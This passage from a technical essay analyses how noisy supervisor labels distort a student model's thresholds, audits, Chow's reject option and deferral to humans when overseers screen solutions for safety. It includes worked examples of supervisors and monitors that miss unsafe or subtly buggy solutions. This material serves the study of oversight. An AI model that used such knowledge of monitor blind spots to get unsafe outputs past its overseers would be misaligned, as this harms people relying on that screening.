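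The simulated annotators met the assumptions by design. A second test used the human annotations in CIFAR-10N, where nothing guarantees them. The task was to tell animals from vehicles, and the original CIFAR-10 labels served as the truth:

| Recalibration | Error against original labels | Error against average annotation | Estimated error from corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 2.83 | 2.44 |
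| To the average annotation | 4.35 | 0.45 | 4.70 |
| To corrected labels | 0.47 | 4.29 | 0.48 |

Someone who judged calibration by the annotations would choose the worst of the three versions. The estimate from corrected labels, which uses no original labels, ranks them correctly. But few photographs are ambiguous between an animal and a vehicle, so this test provides little evidence about cases with intermediate clean posteriors.

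### A small set of trusted labels

An expert can supply true labels directly by checking some of the solutions. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* combines a small audited set, whose cases have both noisy and true labels, with a large set of noisy labels. The audited cases give the flip rates, and the large set gives η̃. Together they give the shifted cutoff that replaces one half, such as 0.6 for the lenient supervisor.

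Cases whose estimated η̃ differs from this cutoff by more than a safety margin get a definite label of 1 or 0. For the rest, the overseer can ask experts, or draw labels at random according to the estimated clean posterior and redraw them each training round. A final classifier then learns from all these labels.

This final classifier is suitable only for decisions at a threshold of one half. If a solution with a clean posterior of 0.7 is outside the safety margin, it gets the label 1, so the classifier learns to rate it as certainly acceptable. The estimated flip rates and noisy posteriors could be used to compute η for every case and then apply a threshold of 0.95, but the method computes η only for cases near the cutoff.

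### Why monotone noise makes audits cheap

Under monotone noise, the overseer doesn't need the flip rates, only the increasing curve that converts ratings into clean posteriors. This curve depends only on the rating, however many features describe a solution. If the student has learned η̃, the height of the curve at 0.87, for example, is the share of solutions rated 0.87 that are acceptable. An expert can estimate that share by checking a random sample of those solutions.

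To set one threshold, the overseer needs to measure only one point on the curve. If 95% of the solutions rated about 0.87 are acceptable, every solution rated higher has at least a 0.95 chance of being acceptable, so the overseer can release them all without auditing them. This also works for the boundary-consistent noise of Menon and colleagues, because the clean posterior never falls as the noisy one rises under that noise.

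If the noise is not monotone, the audit still gives the correct average for the solutions at that rating, but this average may not be accurate for any particular kind of solution. In the earlier example, Python programs rated 0.62 were 65% acceptable and C programs rated 0.59 were 95% acceptable. If both were equally common, an audit of ratings around 0.6 would find about 80% acceptable. The overseer would have to audit each language separately, and the number of trusted labels needed grows with the number of kinds of solution that the supervisor treats differently.

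### How many trusted labels an audit needs

If a share p of solutions is acceptable, the usual 95% margin of error for a random sample of n solutions is 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). To place a share near 0.8 within 0.05, the overseer needs

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246,

or about 250 trusted labels. A margin of 0.02 would take more than 1,500. Neither number depends on how many solutions there are in total, as long as the sample is a small part of them.

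The overseer may instead want to show that bad solutions are rare among those released. If 1% of them were bad, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So if the expert checks about 300 solutions and finds no bad ones, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To reach the same conclusion with one bad solution in the sample, the overseer would need to have planned a sample of 473. Even if only 0.5% of solutions are bad, a sample of 299 will contain at least one bad solution, and so fail the test, 78% of the time. Showing only that at least 95% of solutions are acceptable, at the same confidence, takes 59 checks with no bad ones.

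Measuring the flip rates can take many more labels than checking solutions at the relevant rating. For the lenient supervisor, if ρ₁ is 0.10 but the overseer estimates it as 0.05, a clean posterior of 0.95 is computed as 0.88. To keep this error within 0.02, the overseer must know ρ₁ to within about 0.013, which takes roughly 2,200 solutions known to be acceptable. Checking solutions at the relevant rating gives the same precision with about 460 solutions. Measuring the flip rates is worth the extra labels if the overseer wants to correct a whole training set or use many different thresholds.

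### Supervisors who share errors

Methods that infer flip rates from repeated labels fail if supervisors make the same mistakes. Suppose 90% of solutions are acceptable, 5% have an obvious bug and 5% have a subtle one. Three supervisors catch most obvious bugs but pass solutions with subtle bugs exactly as often as acceptable ones. Their marks are then consistent with 95% of solutions being acceptable. The methods detect whatever property the supervisors' marks all track, which here is the absence of an obvious bug. Adding more supervisors who miss the same bugs doesn't help.

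Partly shared errors also distort the estimates. Suppose two supervisors each have a symmetric flip rate of 0.2, but half of each one's errors are also the other's. They disagree on 20% of solutions, and setting 2f(1 − f) equal to 0.2 gives an estimated flip rate of only 0.11. Correcting with that rate gives a posterior of 0.85 when the clean posterior is 0.95. With three supervisors, all seven frequencies are needed to estimate the seven unknowns, so none is left to test whether errors are independent. With four, there are 15 frequencies and nine unknowns, so the overseer can detect some kinds of dependence, but not the shared blind spot for subtle bugs.

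If the overseer knows each supervisor's flip rates from another source, shared errors do not bias the corrected labels, because each correction uses only that supervisor's own rates. The average of several corrected labels is therefore also unbiased. An overseer who doubts that errors are independent can thus measure the flip rates with trusted labels.

But an expert can miss the same bugs as the supervisors. If the expert notices only half of all bad solutions and finds none in 299 checks, we can conclude only that fewer than 2% are bad. If the expert never notices a particular kind of bug, no number of checks can show that it is rare.

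## Unequal error costs and Chow's reject option

Whether a correct ordering of solutions is enough depends largely on the overseer's situation. An overseer with room for 1,000 solutions only needs to know which 1,000 are best, while one who is penalized for each mistake has to compare each solution's posterior with a threshold set by the error costs. Most research on label noise addresses neither situation. As *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* points out, it aims at overall accuracy and leaves out settings where one kind of error matters more than the other.

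Suppose now that the student screens solutions for safety. Label 1 means unsafe, so η is the probability that a solution is unsafe. A false alarm is sending a safe solution to a human for review, and a miss is releasing an unsafe one.

### How costs set the threshold

Flagging a solution is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and releasing it is a mistake with probability η. The expected costs are therefore (1 − η) × c(false alarm) and η × c(miss), and flagging is cheaper when η exceeds

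t = c(false alarm) / (c(false alarm) + c(miss)).

Elkan derives this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If right decisions also have costs, each c is the cost of the mistake minus the cost of the right decision in the same situation. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, t is 1/20, or 0.05, and the overseer should flag a solution even if it is 94% likely to be safe.

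Elkan's own example is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction although it is probably legitimate. Refusing a fraudulent transaction gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a transaction of x dollars gains 2% of x if it is legitimate and loses all of x if it is fraudulent. The bank should then refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

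(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

The bank should refuse a $50 transaction if the probability of fraud is above 0.23, and a $5,000 one if it is above 0.02. So it should approve a $50 purchase with a 15% chance of fraud and refuse a $5,000 purchase with a 5% chance. A perfect ranking by probability of fraud would put the $50 purchase above the $5,000 one, so the bank can't decide which to refuse from the ranking alone.

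### Costly misses under symmetric noise

In the earlier example, the overseer flags a solution when the posterior exceeds 0.05. If the supervisor flips 10% of all labels at random, the noisy posterior is 0.1 + 0.8η, which is never below 0.10. An overseer who still uses 0.05 therefore flags every solution, including those that are certainly safe. The earlier rule for symmetric noise gives the correct cutoff for the noisy posterior, 0.14.

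For example, suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 19. Suppose also that 90% of solutions have a 1% chance of being unsafe and the other 10% have a 50% chance. The best policy releases the first group, at an expected cost of 0.19 per solution, and flags the second, at 0.50 per solution, for an average of 0.22. Flagging everything costs 0.94 on average, more than four times as much, and the overseer doesn't need a student to do it.

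The flip rate doesn't have to be as high as 10% for this to happen:

| Flip rate | Right cutoff for η̃ | Clean posterior above which a cutoff of 0.05 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.068 | 0.031 |
| 0.04 | 0.086 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | flags everything |

Once the flip rate reaches t, the uncorrected student is useless for this decision, though it still always picks the likelier label. Similarly, if 10% of its fraud labels were flipped at random, Elkan's bank would refuse every transaction above about $195.

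If the overseer replaces the costs with a quota and flags a fixed share of the highest-rated solutions, it needs only their order to apply the quota, but it still needs the flip rate to choose the quota. The right quota is the share of solutions whose clean posterior exceeds 0.05, which depends on the same unknown flip rate as the cutoff. In the example, the student rates the two groups 0.108 and 0.50, and a quota of 10% gives exactly the right decisions. If there were no noise, those same ratings would be the true probabilities, and the overseer should flag everything.

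Ignoring symmetric noise leads only to more of the less costly mistake. The noise moves every posterior towards one half, where flagging is the better choice because t is below one half. If the student has learned η̃ exactly, the overseer may therefore flag some solutions needlessly, but will never release one that should have been flagged. Each needless flag adds at most the cost of one false alarm. If false alarms were the costlier mistake, t would be above one half, and the overseer would flag too few solutions instead of too many.

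### Chow's rule

A classifier can have a third option, which is to withhold its answer at a fixed price. Let an error cost 1, a correct answer 0 and a withheld answer c. The likelier label is wrong with probability 1 − m, where m is the larger of η and 1 − η. Answering is cheaper than withholding when 1 − m is below c, so the classifier should answer only if

m > 1 − c.

At m = 1 − c, predicting the likelier label and withholding a prediction have the same expected loss. Withholding is only worthwhile if its loss c is below one half, because the likelier of two labels is never wrong more than half the time. The rule is named after C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes it and relates the error rate to the share of cases withheld.

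If c = 0.2, the student should answer only when one of the two labels has a probability above 0.8. For a solution with η = 0.9, it should therefore answer "unsafe", with an expected loss of 0.1. If the supervisor flips 20% of labels, the noisy posterior is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. This is below 0.8, so the student withholds its answer, and the expected loss doubles to 0.2. With the correct cutoffs for this flip rate, 0.32 and 0.68, the student would have answered.

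With a flip rate of 0.2, this student never answers, even on solutions that are certainly unsafe, because no noisy confidence exceeds 0.8. The same happens whenever a constant flip rate is at least as high as the penalty for withholding.

An overseer in this position may be better off without the reject option. Suppose 40% of solutions are certainly safe, 30% have η = 0.9 and 30% have η = 0.6:

| Policy | Average cost |
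|---|---|
| Chow's rule with the clean posterior | 0.09 |
| Always give the likelier answer | 0.15 |
| Chow's rule with the noisy posterior | 0.20 |

Symmetric noise does not change which answer is likelier, so the second policy needs no correction. Here it beats the uncorrected reject option because the likelier answer is wrong only 15% of the time, while withholding incurs a loss of 0.2 on every solution.

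Chow's paper also shows how to compute the error rate from the reject function, which gives the share of cases withheld at each rejection threshold. From these shares one can work out how many cases fall at each level of confidence, and a case with confidence m is misclassified with probability 1 − m. The calculation needs no labels, which makes it attractive to an overseer without trustworthy ones, but it does need the clean posterior. If every solution's description determines whether it is safe and the supervisor flips 20% of labels, the student's confidence is 0.8 on every solution. The calculation then gives an error rate of 20%, even though the student makes no errors.

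### A supervisor who misses unsafe solutions

Suppose the supervisor misses 40% of unsafe solutions and never raises a false alarm, so that ρ₁ = 0.4, ρ₀ = 0 and η̃ = 0.6η. A solution with a 30% chance of being unsafe then gets a rating of 0.18, so the student estimates an 82% chance that it is safe. With c = 0.2, that is high enough for the student to label it safe. The true chance is only 70%, so the student should have withheld its answer, which would have reduced the expected cost from 0.3 to 0.2.

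The added cost is 0.1, the same as for the needless rejection under symmetric noise. But there the overseer paid for an unnecessary check, and here the overseer accepts a solution that has a 30% chance of being unsafe. The two kinds of noise lead to the following actions at c = 0.2:

| Clean chance of being unsafe | Right action | Symmetric noise, f = 0.2 | Supervisor who misses 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
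| 0.05 | answer "safe" | 0.23, withhold | 0.03, answer "safe" |
| 0.30 | withhold | 0.38, withhold | 0.18, answer "safe" |
| 0.50 | withhold | 0.50, withhold | 0.30, withhold |
| 0.90 | answer "unsafe" | 0.74, withhold | 0.54, withhold |

Symmetric noise makes the student abstain more often, because it lowers confidence in both labels and never changes which is likelier. Chow's rule with the clean posterior would also give every answer that the student gives. The supervisor who misses unsafe solutions instead pulls all posteriors towards 0, which raises the student's confidence in "safe" and lowers its confidence in "unsafe". A supervisor who only raised false alarms would do the reverse.

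One-sided noise can also do more damage than symmetric noise. Ignoring symmetric noise adds at most c to the expected cost of a case, since the worst outcome is withholding an answer that was certain to be right. Ignoring one-sided noise can add the full cost of an error. If the supervisor misses 85% of some kind of unsafe solution, even a certainly unsafe one gets a rating of 0.15, and the student classifies it as safe with 85% confidence.

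Without the reject option, the supervisor who misses 40% does less harm than one might expect. At the threshold of 0.05, the overseer wrongly releases only solutions with clean posteriors between 0.05 and 0.083. Releasing a solution with an 8% chance of being unsafe has an average cost of 1.52, compared with 0.92 for flagging it. The range is narrow because posteriors near this threshold are small, so a 40% reduction lowers them only slightly.

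*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) examines how errors in the posteriors, whatever their source, affect Chow's rule. Chow's proof that the rule is optimal assumes exact posteriors. In the paper's example, two classes with bell-shaped distributions overlap, and in the overlap the estimated posterior is too high for one class and too low for the other. The rule then accepts some cases it should reject and rejects some it should accept, and moving the single threshold can't correct both mistakes. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class.

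This nearly solves the problem for the supervisor who misses 40%. The right cutoffs on η̃ are 0.12 and 0.48, so the student should answer "safe" only when its noisy confidence in "safe" is above 0.88, and "unsafe" when η̃ is at least 0.48. The rule of Fumera and colleagues applies a threshold only to the likelier label, so it never returns "unsafe" when η̃ is below 0.50. It therefore withholds answers on solutions with η between 0.80 and 0.83, which adds at most about 0.03 to the cost of each.

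They tested class thresholds on two classifiers that had to distinguish five kinds of field in optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland. At rejection rates up to 20%, class thresholds gave both classifiers higher accuracy than a single threshold did. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to measure accuracy, which favours the rule with more thresholds to adjust. The method also needs true labels, because an overseer who adjusts the thresholds using the supervisor's marks will find those that best reproduce the supervisor's judgements, including the misses.

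### Rejection without probabilities

The examples so far leave open whether a method that never estimates probabilities would avoid the problem. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) develops such a method, for reasons other than label noise. Neural networks are often overconfident even when the labels are clean, and Chow's rule doesn't require an exact posterior. At c = 0.2, the rule gives the same answer whether η is 0.88 or 0.96.

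They show that with two classes, Chow's rule amounts to two yes-or-no questions: whether η exceeds c, and whether η exceeds 1 − c. Each is a cost-sensitive problem of the kind Elkan describes. For c = 0.2, the first has the threshold 0.2, which corresponds to misses four times as costly as false alarms, and the second has the threshold 0.8, which corresponds to the opposite ratio. The method works as follows:

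1. Train one classifier for each threshold by giving the two kinds of mistake different weights.
2. If both classifiers say 1, answer 1.
3. If both say 0, answer 0.
4. If only the classifier with the lower threshold says 1, withhold the answer.

With more than two classes, the method trains one classifier per class to predict whether that class has a probability above 1 − c, and withholds the answer if every classifier's output is negative. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the method reproduces Chow's rule for any classification-calibrated loss, including the hinge loss of support vector machines and the sigmoid loss, neither of which yields probabilities.

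This doesn't help with noisy labels, because the weighted mistakes are measured against the supervisor's marks. The classifier for the upper threshold gives false alarms a weight of 0.8 and misses a weight of 0.2. For the earlier solution with η = 0.9 and a flip rate of 0.2, the expected weighted error on true labels is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for predicting 1 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for predicting 0, so the classifier predicts 1. On the supervisor's marks, the error is 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.21 for predicting 1 and 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.15 for predicting 0, so the classifier predicts 0 and the method withholds the answer. This is the same needless rejection as before, even though the method never estimates the probability of 0.74.

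No other training method can avoid this without further information, because the same marks can fit a clean posterior on either side of 0.8. The reduction also shows why a reject option is always exposed to symmetric noise. Since c is below one half, one threshold is below one half and the other is above it, so symmetric noise preserves neither.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested their method on noisy labels, flipping 25% of the training labels at random and trying seven rejection costs from 0.10 to 0.40. The sigmoid-loss version had the lowest overall cost in most cases, and some methods did worse than rejecting every input. With two classes and a flip rate of 0.25, however, a model that has learned η̃ exactly also rejects every input when the rejection cost is 0.25 or less, which covers four of the seven values tested. At those values, a method can therefore beat its competitors by rejecting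 nearly everything. The experiments are good evidence that some losses work better than others on a finite noisy sample, but they don't show that any of them produces the right threshold.

### Cost-sensitive learning with known flip rates

If the overseer knows the flip rates and they depend only on the true label, the problem has a simple solution. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, change the weights in training so that the noise cancels out. To get decisions at a threshold t on the true labels, they give false alarms against the marks a weight of

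a = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)t

and misses a weight of 1 − a. The reason this works takes two lines. On a single case, releasing costs (1 − a)η̃ and flagging costs a(1 − η̃), so releasing costs η̃ − a more than flagging. Substituting the noise equation gives

η̃ − a = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)(η − t).

With true labels and the original weights, the difference would be η − t. The noise shrinks it by the same factor in every case, so any two classifiers keep their order, and the best one on the reweighted marks is also best on the true labels. This holds even if the student is too simple to represent the Bayes classifier.

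The corrected weights can differ a good deal from the real costs, and in either direction. For misses 19 times as costly as false alarms:

| Supervisor | a | Weight of a miss relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0.05 | 19 |
| Flips 10% of all labels | 0.14 | 6 |
| Misses 40% of unsafe solutions | 0.03 | 32 |

Each mark of "unsafe" should count for less when the supervisor flips labels at random, because many of the marks are false alarms, and for more when the supervisor misses unsafe solutions, because too few solutions are marked.

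An overseer can also leave training unchanged and move the cutoff afterwards. For clean labels, Elkan recommends learning from the data as they are and then applying the cost threshold to the estimated probabilities. The same procedure works with noisy labels if the overseer compares η̃ with a instead of t. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) applies this theory to telling gamma rays from particles such as protons. It describes finding the threshold as the only difficulty under class-conditional noise, which leaves the ranking intact.

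Natarajan and colleagues leave the reject option for future work, but two cost-sensitive classifiers can implement it. For the supervisor who misses 40% and a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, the overseer trains one classifier with a = 0.12 and another with a = 0.48. The solution with a noisy posterior of 0.18 falls between these values, so the student correctly withholds its answer.

The experiments in the same paper show why accuracy is a poor guide when costs are unequal. The researchers took a breast cancer dataset with 77 cases in one class and 186 in the other, and flipped 40% of the labels in each class. A support vector machine with adjustable weights reached 70.8% accuracy, about the same as the larger class's share of the data. In a separate comparison using the average of the accuracies on the two classes, the same method scored 50.8%, barely better than guessing. Natarajan and colleagues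 conclude that classifiers tuned for accuracy on such data tend to favour the larger class. If the smaller class is the dangerous one, such a classifier misses most of the dangerous cases.

### Wrong flip rates

Natarajan and colleagues also tested their algorithms with equal flip rates for the two classes but supplied rates that were off by between 0.1 and 0.4. Accuracy usually changed little. This is reassuring only for decisions at a threshold of one half, where a wrong symmetric flip rate does no harm.

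At a threshold of 0.05, the same errors matter a lot. Suppose the true flip rate is 0.2 for both labels, so the correct cutoff is 0.23. An overseer who assumes a rate of 0.1 uses a cutoff of 0.14 and flags everything, because no noisy posterior is that low. An overseer who assumes 0.3 uses a cutoff of 0.32 and releases solutions with up to a 20% chance of being unsafe. Releasing a solution with a 19% chance has an expected loss of 3.61, compared with 0.81 for flagging it. Overestimating the noise is therefore the more dangerous mistake here, and it leads the overseer to release solutions they would have flagged if they had ignored the noise.

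Knowing the average flip rate exactly isn't enough if the rate varies. Suppose the supervisor flips 5% of labels on Python programs and 35% on C programs, and the two languages are equally common. The average is 0.2, and the overseer again uses a cutoff of 0.23. Every C program has a noisy posterior of at least 0.35, so the overseer flags them all. A Python program reaches the cutoff only if its chance of being unsafe is at least 20%, so the overseer can release programs with nearly four times the acceptable risk of 5%. The right cutoffs are 0.095 for Python and 0.365 for C.

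## Deferring to a human

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every withheld answer, no matter who handles the case afterwards. In deferral, the student hands the case to a human, who may also get it wrong, so the overseer needs to know whether the human is more likely to be right than the student. Label noise might preserve this comparison even where it doesn't preserve a threshold such as 0.95.

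### The optimal rule

Let s(x) be the student's chance of being right about case x, and h(x) the human's. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1 − s(x) for answering and 1 − h(x) for deferring. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the best system predicts the most likely label and defers whenever h(x) is at least s(x). The human may have information that the student lacks, so h(x) can be higher than the accuracy of the Bayes classifier.

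Asking a human usually has a price of its own, c. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, study cascades, where a small model passes some cases to a larger and more expensive one. They prove that the small model should defer exactly when

h(x) − s(x) > c,

where h(x) is now the larger model's chance of being right. Chow's rule is the special case in which whoever receives the case never errs.

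Suppose that on some kind of solution the human is right 90% of the time, the student is right 80%, and the penalty c for deferring is 0.08. Deferring raises the chance of being right by 0.10, which is more than c, so the student should defer.

To learn the rule without a set penalty for deferring, Mozannar and Sontag use training examples that consist of a case, its true label and the human's answer. The student has one output for each label and one for deferring. Training always raises the output for the true label, and also raises the deferral output when the human's answer matches that label. With unlimited data, the likelier label's share of the total output approaches s/(1 + h), where h is the human's accuracy, and the deferral output's share approaches h/(1 + h). In the example these shares are 0.42 and 0.47, so the student defers.

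### How symmetric noise affects the comparison

If the labels are noisy, training can only use how often each answer agrees with the supervisor's mark. Suppose the noise is symmetric with flip rate f, and the supervisor's errors are independent of the human's answer, given the case and its true label. The earlier relation between noisy and true error rates then holds for accuracy too, so an answer that is right with probability a agrees with the mark with probability f + (1 − 2f)a. This applies to the student and to the human, so the gap between them becomes

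noisy gap = (1 − 2f)(h − s).

The factor is positive, so the gap keeps its sign. If asking the human is free (c = 0), the decision depends only on that sign, so symmetric noise never changes it, even if the flip rate is unknown and varies from case to case.

With a price, the flip rate matters again. The student now defers only if h − s exceeds c/(1 − 2f). In the example with c = 0.08:

| Flip rate | Human's agreement with the marks | Student's agreement | Gap | Decision |
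|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | defer |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.09 | defer |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.06 | answer |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.02 | answer |

At a flip rate of 0.2, the decision is wrong and loses 0.02 per case. The loss from ignoring the noise can't exceed 2fc/(1 − 2f), which is about 0.05 here. An overseer who knows f can avoid this loss by multiplying the price by 1 − 2f. The corrected price is 0.048, which is below the gap of 0.06, so the decision is now correct.

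Symmetric noise thus makes the student defer too rarely, whereas under Chow's rule it made the student withhold too many answers because it lowered the student's apparent accuracy but left the penalty for withholding unchanged. With deferral, noise lowers the human's apparent accuracy too. Since the student is right at least half the time, the noisy gap between the human's accuracy and the student's can't exceed 1/2 − f, so a student with a deferral penalty of 0.08 stops deferring altogether once f reaches 0.42.

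Research on deferral often uses a small but nonzero penalty for deferring. For example, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds 0.05 to each expert's error in one experiment. With a flip rate of 0.2, a penalty of 0.05 would require the human to be better by more than 0.083.

Even without a penalty for deferring, the human and the student have to be compared separately on each kind of case. Suppose the supervisor again mislabels 10% of Python programs and 40% of C programs. The human is 5 points less accurate than the student on Python and 10 points more accurate on C, and the two languages are equally common. A deferral rule that treats both languages the same should defer, because the human is 2.5 points more accurate on average. But measured against the supervisor's labels, the human is 4 points less accurate on Python and only 2 points more accurate on C, so the human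 looks 1 point worse on average.

### Unequal flip rates

A supervisor who favours one label also favours whoever gives that label more often. Suppose each solution is acceptable with probability 0.6. The student calls every solution acceptable and is right 60% of the time. A strict human rejects every unacceptable solution but also rejects 40% of the acceptable ones, and is right 76% of the time.

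The lenient supervisor from earlier passes 30% of bad solutions and rejects 10% of good ones. The student agrees with this supervisor's marks 66% of the time, while the human agrees with them only 63% of the time. The student therefore judges the cases itself instead of deferring, even though the human is 16 points more accurate and there is no penalty for asking.

### Budgets and limits on particular errors

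An overseer may have a fixed amount of human time instead of a price per case. Jitkrittum and colleagues also state the problem this way, capping the share of cases deferred. The best rule then defers the cases with the largest gap h − s, up to the cap. A constant flip rate shrinks every gap by the same factor and preserves their order, so the overseer doesn't need to know the rate.

A varying flip rate can change the order of the gaps between the human and the student. If the human is better by 6 points on Python and by 20 points on C, the gaps measured with noisy labels are 4.8 and 4 points. An overseer with time for only half of the cases would send the human the Python programs and gain 6 points on them, instead of 20 on the C programs. Deferring still helps, because the human is better than the student on every deferred case.

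*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) derives optimal rules for deferring to a human under several limits on particular kinds of error. When accuracy is the only goal, the rule compares the probability of each label with the probability that the human is right. Capping the share of one class that the system gets wrong also requires knowing how common that class is and the probability that a case belongs to it and the human misses it.

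Symmetric noise distorts these quantities badly when the class is rare. Suppose 10% of solutions are bad, and the student and human together catch 95% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of good ones. If the supervisor flips 20% of labels at random, 26% of solutions are labeled bad, and most of those are actually good. Measured against these labels, the system appears to miss 67% of bad solutions, when it actually misses 5%. An overseer who caps the miss rate at 10% would reject this system, even though its true miss rate is below the cap.

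### Deferring on confidence alone

Many systems defer when the model's confidence is low, without estimating the human's accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tests this rule on judging whether statements are factually correct. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. Sending the humans every case where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less raised accuracy to 89.3%. The paper attributes the gain to fairly well-calibrated confidence and to human accuracy falling less than the AI's on those cases.

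Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence is enough only when ranking cases by s(x) gives the same order as ranking them by s(x) − h(x). This is true, for instance, if the human is equally accurate on all cases. Deferring on confidence can fail badly if the second decision-maker is a specialist. In one of their experiments, the second model was trained mainly on pictures of dogs, and this rule sent it other pictures that it was bad at classifying.

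Label noise adds another problem, because it can change the order of confidence. In the following example the human is equally accurate on both kinds of case, so confidence alone would work with clean labels:

| Flip rate | Student's accuracy | Human's accuracy | Student's noisy confidence | Human's agreement with the marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

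Deferring by confidence alone puts the first kind of case ahead of the second, which is the wrong order. Comparing the last two columns gives the right decision for both. Label noise also changes which cases fall below a fixed confidence threshold, as in Chow's rule. If the flip rate were 0.2 for all cases and the student had learned the noisy posterior, a threshold of 0.62 would defer cases with a true confidence as high as 0.70.

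### Cascades trained on noisy labels

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested deferral under label noise with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They chose 0, 10 or 25 classes and gave every training picture in those classes a label drawn at random from all 100. They then trained a small network and a somewhat larger one on these labels and compared several ways of deferring from the small network to the larger one.

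Besides confidence, they tried rules that estimate the gap h − s. A very small network receives the first model's output probabilities and learns to predict, for example, whether the second model is right where the first is wrong. It trains on held-out pictures and decides without running the second model.

When some classes had noisy labels, the learned rules were more accurate than confidence-based deferral over a large range of deferral rates. Confidence-based deferral sent pictures from the noisy classes to the larger model, which had learned nothing useful about them either. The learned rules could leave these pictures with the smaller model and defer others instead. A cascade of three models gave the same result, as did a test on Mini-ImageNet, another photograph collection, with 60% label noise.

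Jitkrittum and colleagues describe changing the training labels in their CIFAR-100 test but don't say whether the test labels were clean. Either way, both models would do badly on the noisy classes, because random training labels give them no way to recognise those pictures. The experiment therefore shows mainly that noise can make some cases hopeless for both models, and is weaker evidence about whether noisy labels give the right comparison between them.

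The advice to give up on such cases also doesn't apply when the human never learned from the noisy labels. That human could probably name most of the pictures, so the student's low confidence would be a good reason to defer. But if the held-out labels were random too, any answer would agree with them only 1% of the time. Asking the human would then show no measured advantage, and the learned rule would give up on the cases where the human could help most.

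### When the same human supplies the labels

The results for c = 0 assume that the human and the supervisor make independent errors. Often they are the same person. If the overseer scores that person's answers against marks that the person also supplied, the agreement is 100%, and the human looks infallible. The rule then becomes

defer when the larger of η̃(x) and 1 − η̃(x) is below 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule applied to the noisy posterior, which here is the probability that the human will answer 1. The student answers if it can predict the human's answer and defers if it can't, whether or not the human is right. At c = 0, it defers on every input for which it can't predict the human's answer with certainty.

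Suppose the human, like the earlier supervisor, mislabels 30% of every kind of solution at random. The student makes no errors, so it agrees with the human's labels only 70% of the time. With a deferral penalty of 0.08, the student defers every solution to the human, and accuracy falls from 100% to 70%.

Having the human mark the same solutions again would reveal this kind of error. If the slips are independent, the second marks agree with the first only 58% of the time. This is below the student's 70%, so the student correctly keeps the cases.

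Repeated marking doesn't reveal a lasting misconception. If the human passes every solution with a certain subtle bug, the marks on those solutions agree perfectly across both rounds, and the student learns to pass them too, so deferring to the same human wouldn't help. Another human who always catches the bug would disagree with all of these marks, so the student wouldn't defer to that human, who could have corrected it.

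*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies what to do when reviewers have limited time, and its model treats human answers as perfect labels. That is reasonable if the humans are close to perfect. Otherwise, the student's mistakes count only when the human would have answered differently.

### Partly shared errors

Two different people can also share errors, for example because they had the same training. Let q be the probability that the supervisor and the human are both wrong about a case, minus what it would be if their errors were independent. Shared errors raise the human's agreement with the marks, and the gap becomes

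noisy gap = (1 − 2f)(h − s) + 2q.

The added term can change the decision even when asking the human is free. Suppose the supervisor and the human are each wrong about 20% of some kind of solution, and the student is wrong about 10%:

| Share of the human's errors that the supervisor also makes | Human's agreement | Student's agreement | Decision at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 0.68 | 0.74 | answer |
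| 50% | 0.80 | 0.74 | defer |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.74 | defer |

The student should answer in all three cases. The decision changes once the human shares more than 35% of their errors with the supervisor. If the two tend to err on different cases, q is negative, and the human looks worse than if their errors were independent.

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, study systems in which the people who receive deferred cases also supply all the training labels. The system combines their answers into one label and gives more weight to those who agreed with it. Suppose three quarters of the experts guess on cases from group A but are always right on group B, and the rest do the opposite. If the system starts by picking an expert at random, its expected accuracy is 62.5% on group A and 87.5% on group B. They prove that training doesn't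 shrink this difference, because experts gain weight by agreeing with labels that contain the same bias.

Their solution is to start with outside information about who is good at what, such as each moderator's dialect or each expert's score on a few posts with trusted labels. In a simulation with two experts, each reliable on a different group of cases, a weak hint about which expert suited which group raised accuracy from 60% to 92%. In a content moderation test with 40 simulated experts, hints about two experts per dialect raised accuracy only from 79% to 82%. The hints have to be mostly right, because the theorem on discovering further accurate experts requires that more than half of the starting weight for each group go to accurate ones.

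### Recent work with incomplete or noisy data

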